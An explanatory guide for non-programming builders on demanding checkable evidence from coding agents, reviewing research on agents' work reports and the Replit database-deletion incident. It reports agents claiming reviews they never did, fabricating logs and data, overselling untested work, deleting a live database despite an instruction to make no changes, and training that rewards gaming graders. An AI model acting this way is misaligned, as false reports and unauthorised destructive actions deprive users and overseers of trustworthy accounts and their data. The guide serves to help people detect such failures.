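# Asking a coding agent for verifiable evidence instead of assurances

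## What a coding agent hands back, and what a builder can see of it

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software, runs commands on a computer and reports what it did. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, and services such as Lovable, Replit and Bolt offer something similar inside a web page. People who have never learned to program use these tools to build working websites by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a way of working in which the programmer accepts every change without reading it and can "forget that the code even exists" (Sarkar and Drosos, *Vibe coding*, 2025).

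A coding agent ends its work with a message that the work is done. The builder, the person who directs the agent and decides whether to accept the work, can check this by looking at the code if they know how to read it. Otherwise, they have only the message and whatever else they think to ask for, such as a screenshot, a recording, a live demonstration, a log, the contents of a database, or a test that a second person can run again.

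### How a session runs

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the rest as a harness of instructions the user never sees and tools the model can call, for instance to edit a file or run a command. His working definition of an agent, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

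The loop starts with the builder's request. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own agent, the builder asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests to see which fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model, which uses it to decide the next step, and one request can set off dozens of steps.

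According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the session ends when the model returns a final answer instead of calling another tool. In an ordinary session, that depends only on the model's own judgment that it has finished or needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the agent "hands back something it believes works".

The session leaves two records. The transcript lists the messages, commands and command outputs in order, and Claude Code saves it as a text file on the builder's computer. The work report is the closing message, in which the agent says what it did and what now works. Most builders read only the report, understandably, since a transcript can run to hundreds of technical entries. But the model writes the report and can leave things out or get them wrong, whereas the outputs in the transcript come from the computer that ran the commands.

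The agent's report can also be based on less information than the builder expects. When a session grows long, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from the beginning. An agent can also give part of the job to a subagent, a second agent that has its own working memory and returns only a summary of what it did.

### Behind the screen

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) compared the layouts of several popular building tools. In Replit, Lovable and Bolt, the chat with the agent sits on the left and a live preview of the application fills the rest of the window. So the builder sees the agent's messages and the application's screen, which is only one part of a web application.

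The screen, or front end, is what users look at and click on. The back end runs behind the screen. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes it for non-programmers as the server-side logic, databases and infrastructure. The server is the program that receives and handles requests from the screen. The database stores information even when nobody has the page open. Most applications also rely on services that other companies run, typically for email and card payments.

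For example, a customer on a village hall's booking site picks Saturday at 2 pm and presses "Book". The browser sends the request to the server, which should check that the slot is free, write the booking into the database, ask an email service to send a confirmation, and answer the browser. The browser then shows "Booked!". It can still show that message if any of the steps in between fails or is missing.

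The hall committee has four requirements, and each can fail behind a screen that looks right:

| Requirement | Where it succeeds or fails | How it can fail unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A booking survives a page reload | Database | The page shows the booking from the browser's temporary memory, and nothing reaches the database |
| A confirmation email arrives | Outside email service | The page announces an email that the service rejected or never received |
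| No two customers can book the same slot | Server and database | The calendar greys out taken slots, but two people who opened it earlier can both press "Book" |
| One customer cannot see another's bookings | Server | The page lists only the customer's own bookings, while the server hands over the rest to anyone who requests them |

Failures of this sort occur in practice. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web applications in four scripted stages, then compared the results with expectations written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures. One application was a speaker scheduler, similar to the village hall site. All three systems first enforced the rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot, then dropped it when a later request allowed several speakers per slot. Lovable's version also lost both the speaker list and the schedule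 when reloaded. Vir and colleagues also give a made-up shopping example in which the page shows "Discount applied!" although the program has neither saved nor displayed the new total.

Researchers who evaluate agent-built applications therefore test the parts separately. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) starts by checking whether the application installs and launches, and has separate tests for the server. To test stored data, the evaluators create or change something, restart the application, and check whether the data is still there.

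The site usually exists in more than one running copy. Each copy, with its own data, is called an environment. The agent normally works in the development environment, where bookings are invented and mistakes do no harm. Customers use the production environment. The same revision, or identifiable saved version of the software, can work in development and fail in production. For example, production may lack the password for the email service, or development may use a mock, a stand-in that imitates the email service and accepts every message without sending any.

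The difference also matters for safety. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo changes to databases, outside services or deployments (putting a new revision into production). An agent that tests the double-booking rule on the live site may change the hall's real diary in ways that an undo command can't reverse.

### Two replies to one request

Suppose the builder asks the agent to make bookings survive a page reload. The agent might reply, "Done! Bookings now persist after a reload. I tested the whole flow and everything works." Or it might reply, "In the development copy, I booked Saturday at 2 pm under the name Ottoline Pike and reloaded the page. I've attached screenshots from before and after the reload, and the matching row from the bookings table. I haven't tried the production copy."

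The first reply is an assurance, a statement that something works with nothing attached that could show otherwise. It may well be true. Its last sentence sounds like evidence, but "I tested" is another statement that the builder can only believe or doubt. The second reply includes two screenshots and a database row as artifacts, which are things offered as evidence. Without any knowledge of code, the builder can open the development copy and look for Ottoline Pike. If she isn't there, something is wrong.

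The second reply also covers less, since it concerns one booking in one environment and does not address the email, the double bookings or the privacy of other customers. Its narrow scope helps the builder see what remains to be checked. Agents can also produce false or flattering artifacts, so a screenshot is not conclusive on its own.

### How builders check now

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, in three groups of 54: non-developers with no programming training, novices with some coursework or small projects behind them, and professionals who write or review code for work or research. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, in early 2026. They received 181 responses and discarded 13 as incomplete and 6 as implausibly fast.

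All three groups gave a median answer of 4, on a five-point scale of agreement, to the statement that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run. Their views of code quality did not differ significantly either. But non-developers agreed more than professionals that they prompt again instead of debugging (median 4 against 3) and that they sometimes give up because they cannot understand the AI's code (4 against 2). About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while novices most often answered "often". The only respondents who answered "never" were non-developers.

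Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap, in which awareness of the risks is widespread but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify depends on experience. They present it as an interpretation of self-reports that still needs testing through observation, and that caution seems right. Group membership no longer predicted the answers once they accounted for how much people code without AI and how long and how heavily they have used AI, though the estimates are imprecise enough that a real difference between the groups could remain. More hours of coding without AI were associated with more frequent checking, but 46% of non-developers never code without AI.

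The survey is limited as evidence about coding agents in two ways. Three quarters of respondents used ChatGPT, and only one of the 54 non-developers named Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so the answers mostly describe work with chatbots. The questions also don't specify what counts as a check. Non-developers and professionals gave the same median answer, 4, to the statement that they test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it. Someone who cannot read code presumably means something different by that, most likely that they tried the program. All three groups agreed, again with a median of 4, that they usually run the code once to see if it works, and that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes.

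*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, found these habits too. It drew 518 accounts of how people vibe code from 101 blog posts, articles and other informal publications, and 132 of the accounts concerned quality control. In 36% of those, the person skipped it, and in 29% they tested or edited the code by hand. Another 18% described uncritical trust, accepting the code on the assumption that it works, and 10% left the checking to the AI that had written the code. Only 2% were classed as "run and see", where a program that runs counts as correct, but this understates how common the habit was because the "skipped" category also includes people who relied on the code running without errors.

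These are shares of accounts, not people. The review also looked for accounts of light checking and excluded experienced developers who kept up full oversight, so it is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

In three other studies of people working with coding agents, all of the participants could program. For *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 11 student developers, who each worked once with an agent and once with an assistant that only proposed changes. The students looked at the running application in 83% of cycles (from one request to the next) with the agent, against 47% with the assistant. They read the code in roughly a third of cycles with the agent and about two thirds with the assistant. The most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the request to the application, without reading the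 code or the agent's account of its changes. The sample is tiny and the sessions lasted only 20 minutes, but if student programmers using an agent tend to judge its work by the running application, people who can't read code will surely do the same.

Experienced developers drift less, at least on familiar tasks. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 of them working with agents. Nine, all on tasks within their expertise, reviewed every change the agent made. Three on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily read the code, but sceptically monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Those three are the closer model for a builder who can't read code.

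Looking at outputs does not guarantee seeing the one that reveals a defect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills small tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the provided checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% and advanced programmers 57.1%. In 79% of the missed cases, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

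In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required check, but often only with a generic one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Only 35 cases included a targeted check that could have exposed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the balance should come to zero. For the village hall, the equivalent check is to have a second customer try to book Saturday at 2 pm.

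## How often agents' reports of finished work are wrong

If a builder's own checks miss a defect, the builder has only the agent's work report to rely on, so it matters how often that report is wrong. Three research groups measured this in 2026 and published headline figures of 80%, 37% and 1.8%, which can all be right because the groups counted different things.

### Reviews that left files unopened

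In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of files to review and compared each agent's final response with its transcript. They define overclaiming as reporting work, or a level of completion, that the agent's records contradict. The standard example is claiming to have read a file the agent never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the work turns out well.

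Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's server and network settings (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work from 519 documents about outstanding tasks. Each of the eight commercial models tested can take in any task's whole folder at once, so agents using those models had no technical reason to skip files.

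The commercial models ran in their makers' own tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ran in Claude Code. All twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks because of its security safeguards. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A file counted as touched if the output of any tool the agent used included a single line unique to that file, however long the file was. Even under this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

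A separate model then sorted those 774 runs by what the agent had told the user. Its input was the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and the list of touched and untouched files. In 409 runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and in 152 it admitted this. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, so reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all 1,140 runs. The sorting looks reliable, because when the researchers repeated it eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report contained a false claim or only an omission.

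| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Some agents claimed to have read files they never opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment files and wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample". Other reports misled by omission, which is harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Compiling translates a file into a form the computer can run, without showing the model what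 the file contains. The agents could always have reported honestly, as Opus 5 did in one proof review when it listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Some runs falsely claimed a complete review, and others didn't mention the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 54. Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

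The prompts also asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, much as a builder who doubts a work report might ask, "What exactly did you check?" Even so, four in five of the incomplete reviews came with a misleading answer. The researchers didn't test prompts without this question, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent misleading answers.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each folder to see whether the unread files mattered. In the billing service, for example, the program stored full payment card numbers and returned them on request. Before the experiment, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would report each defect and would stop reporting it once they removed it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 720 of 1,237 defects (58.2%), compared with 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) for agents that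 touched every file. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so the 1.8 ratio between the two miss rates is rough.

Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read them all, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Falsely claiming a complete review didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more. But a user who reads "I checked everything" doesn't know to look further, as they would if the agent had said "I covered about a third of this."

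Even a complete review missed about a third of the defects. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a familiar argument and reconstruct it without checking the proof as written.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. The closest equivalent for the village hall site is a request such as "go through the whole site and make sure no customer can see another's bookings". If an agent replies to that sort of request by saying it checked everything, the claim deserves very little trust. OverclaimBench has no figure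 for a small job such as making bookings survive a reload.

### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They drew two separate samples, one to learn what kinds of claims go wrong and one to learn how often.

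To study the kinds of error, they collected cases in which a user challenged a claim in a work report and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They could compare 339 of these claims with the session records. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of disputed claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes for a dropdown menu were in place, but the page's own add and edit controls still used plain text boxes |
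| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although no check had isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned an older revision |

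Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, the agent called the work complete or correct although a required part was missing or a problem remained. In 71, the software failed under a condition the agent had promised it would handle. In another 56, the agent treated something it had actually done as proof of more than it showed. For example, one agent tested whether a rebuilt plug-in would start, using a mock in place of the program it plugs into. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

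In many of these cases, the edits and passing tests were real. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong copy of the project. A wrong report may well describe real work but claim more than the agent achieved. These cases include only the errors that a developer noticed and an agent conceded. Someone who sees only the application's screen would probably catch fewer errors, and a different mix of them.

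For the second sample, Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. After removing reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, they had 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records of the work that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100 of them.

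The researchers counted a claim as unsupported only if they found contrary evidence or the claim clearly went beyond the records. The lack of a test wasn't enough. They also left out claims they couldn't settle, so the real share could be higher. But one wrong number was enough for a report to count, even if nothing depended on that number. Yang and colleagues describe the 37% as a finding about these reports, not a general rate. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and unsuccessful sessions may be missing.

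Once a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases pull up the averages. The slowest tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These times include only the agent's responses and the commands it ran, not the time users spent reading, trying the software and deciding what to ask. For a builder who can't read code, that time may be the larger part. The figures also exclude false claims that nobody challenged.

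*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Zhang used a language model to judge whether a reasonable user, reading only the agent's messages, would think the work more complete or better verified than the transcript supports.

A case counted as severe only if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live or an irreversible deletion that the agent described as safe, or if the conduct was blatant, such as inventing a test result. The judge had instructions to treat unclear cases as not severe. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the results as the user's decisions.

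In one case of overselling that didn't meet the bar, the agent fixed a missing menu link and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login that the agent couldn't get past. The user could check the fix by looking at the menu. When Transluce included cases like this, the share of sessions with overselling rose from 1.8% to 34.7%.

### What the developers' own tests show

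AI companies publish some of their own measurements in the system cards that accompany new models. The lowest figure of all comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Anthropic ran an automated classifier over episodes from the model's training to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all wrong reports.

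Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5.1 for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. Its score is useful for comparing models but can't be converted into a percentage of wrong reports. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor cheema, cites Anthropic's own analysis of its models' internal activity, which linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of such sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so it is hard to know how far to trust the improvement.

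OpenAI tests for related behaviour, with sections on "coding deception" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). The problem may be getting worse. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. This evidence is second-hand, and Owen notes that the headline doesn't name the model used for comparison. Without a starting rate, "twice as likely" could describe a rare fault or a common one.

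### Why the figures are so far apart

| Result | Out of what | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80.4% | File reviews that the agent had left incomplete | A false claim of a complete review, or no mention of the gap |
| 37.2% | Single work reports from real projects | At least one false or unsupported claim of any size |
| 34.7% | Whole sessions from real projects | Overselling of any severity |
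| 1.8% | The same sessions | Overselling with serious consequences or blatant conduct |
| 0.18% | Training episodes of Mythos 5.1 | A clear-cut contradiction between report and actions |

The 34.7% and 1.8% figures differ only in severity, since they come from the same sessions and the same judge. The 34.7% is close to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found by hand. This may be partly coincidence, because a session can contain many work reports, but it suggests that the two groups were seeing the same thing.

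The 80.4% is higher mainly because it is a percentage of unfinished work only, on tasks that the researchers had made long and tedious, so it is not the chance that a given "Done!" is false. Rates also depend heavily on the task and the measure. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, yet Anthropic's classifier flagged only 0.20% of its training episodes. Rates depend on the users too. Transluce applied its overselling test to 3,627 of its own coding sessions and found overselling of any severity in 5.7% of them, about a sixth of the rate in SWE-chat.

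I think the best available guess is that one in three ordinary work reports contains a claim that won't hold up. The SWE-chat users were developers, so the rate may be different for builders who can't read code. It may also be out of date, because Opus 4.6 handled 3,741 of the 4,788 sessions that Transluce judged, and newer models have replaced it. Anthropic's figures suggest that its later models contradict themselves less often, but OverclaimBench tested several of them and still found many false claims.

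Severe cases are rare in any one session, but the chance of encountering one grows with the number of sessions. If every session carried an independent 1.8% risk, a builder would have about a 60% chance of at least one severe case over 50 sessions. This is only a rough estimate, because real sessions aren't independent and some kinds of projects surely carry more risk than others.

### Why agents overclaim

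The most common explanation for false reports is that training can reward them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of finished work, it rewards both, and the report takes much less effort.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, graders may prefer confident summaries. An agent that admits to having read a third of the files might then score lower than one that claims to have read them all, so training would discourage the admission. Second, the training tasks may be too easy. If the agent always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when someone gives the agent a long, tedious job.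 Both explanations fit the OverclaimBench results, and the researchers tested neither.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a computer would return after a command. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate.

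Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often reasoned about a grader during training, even when the task description didn't mention one. It did so in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. But the rate stayed fairly constant as training went on, and Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases led the model to game the grader.

I doubt incentives explain every wrong report. An agent gains nothing by miscounting to-do files. An agent may also have reasoned badly, as people do, when it takes a test against a mock as proof that the real thing will start. The training explanation is most convincing for cases like the one proof out of 240, where the agent's own records plainly contradict the claim and an accurate sentence would have been easy to write.

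According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has tried to train this problem out of its models by giving them impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that change. In OverclaimBench, they claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and misled the user in 93.6%, compared with 80.4% for all models together.

Nobody has tested the same models without the training, so this doesn't prove that it had no effect. It may have worked for the situation it covered, in which an agent with an impossible task can report the obstacle. Nothing prevented the OverclaimBench agents from opening the remaining files, so to report accurately they would have had to admit skipping work they could have done. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because they think the pressure to appear finished exists throughout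 the later stage of training.

Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, since an agent can avoid a false claim by saying less. Already, 99 of the 205 misleading GPT-5.6 reports made no false claim of a complete review but didn't mention the unread files.

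## What makes one piece of evidence stronger than another

Asking for an artifact gives a builder more than a bare "Done!", but agents can also produce artifacts for software that doesn't work. The harder that would be, the stronger the evidence. If a broken booking site could have produced the same screenshot, the screenshot is weak evidence, however convincing it looks.

### Four ways an artifact can mislead

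Suppose the agent building the village hall's site sends something to show that bookings survive a page reload. The artifact could mislead the builder in any of these ways:

- The agent fabricated it. It wrote out a test log, complete with timings, for a test that never ran, or typed a booking into the chat that isn't in the database.
- The agent selected it. It tried four bookings, one survived, and it sent a screenshot of that one.
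- It belongs to another revision or environment. The booking survives in the development copy, but the live site still runs last week's revision.
- It is genuine but proves less than the agent claims. The page really did show "Booked!", which leaves open whether the server saved anything.

An agent can mislead the builder without making anything up. If it gets a feature working on the fifth attempt, it will naturally show that attempt, and the builder won't learn that the feature works only some of the time.

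Mixing up environments is easy too. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, builders can copy development data into production when they first publish an app. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records, so a live calendar full of bookings may contain none from customers.

Each problem needs its own remedy. The builder needs a source that the agent can't write to in order to prevent fabrication, and has to choose the case to prevent selection. Checking the web address and the revision reveals a mix-up of copies. Following the action through to its result, such as an email in an inbox, reveals an exaggerated claim. Proving that a screenshot is authentic rules out fabrication but none of the other three problems.

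### Unsupported claims and forged evidence in 547 incidents

Agents do sometimes forge evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied failures that users of AI coding tools had reported during ordinary work. They started with 16,586 issues, the public problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three language models voted on which ones were relevant, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures. Three of the study's 33 categories concern what the agent told the user:

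| Category in the study | Incidents | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 86 (15.7%) | The agent claims to have done or investigated something, with no sign that it did | An agent repeatedly said it had undone an unauthorised change to a settings file, but the change was still there |
| Fabrication | 53 (9.7%) | The agent also forges supporting evidence, such as command output or data | After causing a crash, an agent invented a history of saved changes that put the blame elsewhere |
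| False assurance | 50 (9.1%) | The agent presents flawed or unchecked work so confidently that it discourages checking | An agent called code ready for production although it had introduced 16 serious security holes |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" and "fabrication" as names for patterns in the models' output and make no claim about what the models intended.

The counts can't be added up, because one incident can belong to several categories. They also depend on how the researchers sorted the incidents. For example, a separate tally of what agents did lists 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the table. The percentages aren't rates per task, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and produced no issue. Successful forgeries are also missing, because a user who believes a forged log won't report it.

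Still, forged evidence turned up often enough, relative to unsupported claims, that a builder shouldn't treat an attachment as proof. In the settings file incident, the agent said that a comparison of the old and new files showed no changes, when the changes were still there. A builder who can't read code might well have found that more persuasive than a plain "I undid it", although both were statements by the same agent.

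### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it daily. The case became famous because the agent deleted a live database, but what the agent told Lemkin before and after the deletion is at least as interesting to a builder weighing evidence.

Lemkin's complaints about false evidence came first. On 17 July he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program) (TechTarget, *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

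On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, although he had told it to make no more changes. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an article by his company, SaaStr, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data, but it worked when Lemkin tried it.

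Replit confirmed part of this. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts from 20 July in which the chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, which he called unacceptable. Masad said that backups existed and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit also confirmed the data was back and blamed "hallucination" for the agent's statement that recovery was impossible.

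In its quoted statements, the company doesn't address the 4,000 invented people or the false test results, though a spokesperson discussed hallucinations as a general problem in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). Those two allegations therefore rest on Lemkin's account. They may well be true, but The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events.

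According to TechTarget's dates, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data the day before he posted about the deletion. These look like separate problems, though some retellings present the fictional people as an attempt to hide the deletion.

A directory with 4,000 invented entries looks finished to someone who judges an app by its screen. Searching it for a few people who ought to be there would quickly expose the fabrication. The environments mattered too, because SaaStr had assumed that the preview and the live app used separate databases when they shared one. Replit has since made the separation automatic.

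The agent's false statement about recovery was bad news, which people tend to believe more readily than boasting. But the agent offered nothing to support it, and according to The Stack, Replit's own quick-start guide said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known at the time what he had since learned. The agent's widely shared confession that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because it was just more text from the model whose statements had just proved wrong.

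### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule describes how much an artifact should change a builder's mind. It is simplest with odds. If a feature is three times as likely to work as not, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The rule is:

> posterior odds = prior odds × P(artifact if it works) / P(artifact if it does not)

The prior odds are the builder's odds that the feature works before seeing the artifact, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P stands for probability. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the artifact would appear if the feature worked divided by how often it would appear if the feature didn't.

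The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that the feature works, given the artifact, is P(works) × P(artifact if it works) / P(artifact). The probability that it doesn't work, given the artifact, has the same form, with the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(artifact) and leaves the rule.

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the artifact is worthless as evidence, because it would turn up just as often whether or not the feature works. Fabrication, selection, mix-ups between copies and exaggerated claims all lower the ratio by raising its denominator, the probability that a broken feature comes with a good-looking artifact.

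OverclaimBench, the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, provides the counts needed to apply this to an agent's claim that it reviewed everything. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and left files untouched in 774, so the prior odds of a complete review were 366 to 774, a probability of 32%. The agent still claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, so P(claim if incomplete) is 409/774, or 53%.

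Smyth and colleagues didn't count how many of the 366 complete runs came with the same claim. The most favourable assumption is that all of them did, so P(claim if complete) is 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.53, or about 1.9, and the posterior odds are 366 to 409, so at most 47% of the claims were true. If only 80% of the complete runs came with the claim, the figure would be 42%.

Reading "I reviewed every file" should raise a user's confidence that the agent touched every file from 32% to at most 47%. Even that is generous, given how little counted as touching a file. The ceiling was 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, 52% for Claude Opus 5 and 69% for Grok-4.6. Grok's was higher because it rarely made the claim falsely, though it may also have rarely made it when it was true. The ceiling was zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the claim falsely 22 times and never touched every file. For a small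 job, the starting confidence would be higher than the 32% for these long reviews.

The same arithmetic shows why a builder's own trial usually beats a screenshot. Suppose the builder thinks it equally likely that bookings survive a reload and that they don't. The agent sends a screenshot of a booking that it chose. Alternatively, the builder books a slot under a name invented on the spot, closes the browser, and looks for the name on another device. All the numbers below are illustrative:

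| | Screenshot chosen by the agent | Builder's own trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a good result if bookings survive | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of a good result if they don't | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 19 |
| Probability that bookings survive, starting from 50% | 61% | 95% |

If bookings do survive, both checks nearly always pass. They differ when the software is broken, because an agent can still get a good-looking screenshot by taking it before the reload or by choosing the one case that works. There are far fewer ways for a broken site to show a newly invented name on a second device. The name is a fresh value, an input that no artifact prepared earlier can contain.

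Collecting more weak artifacts of the same kind helps little if a single fault could produce them all. If five screenshots were independent, their ratios of 1.6 would multiply to about 10 and bring the probability to 91%. But if the page shows bookings from the browser's temporary memory, that one fault can produce all five screenshots. They then count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays near 61%.

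The ratio also depends on the claim. The builder's trial is strong evidence that bookings survive a reload, but almost no evidence about whether two customers can book the same slot. A single booking goes through whether or not the site blocks double bookings, so the ratio for that claim is about 1.

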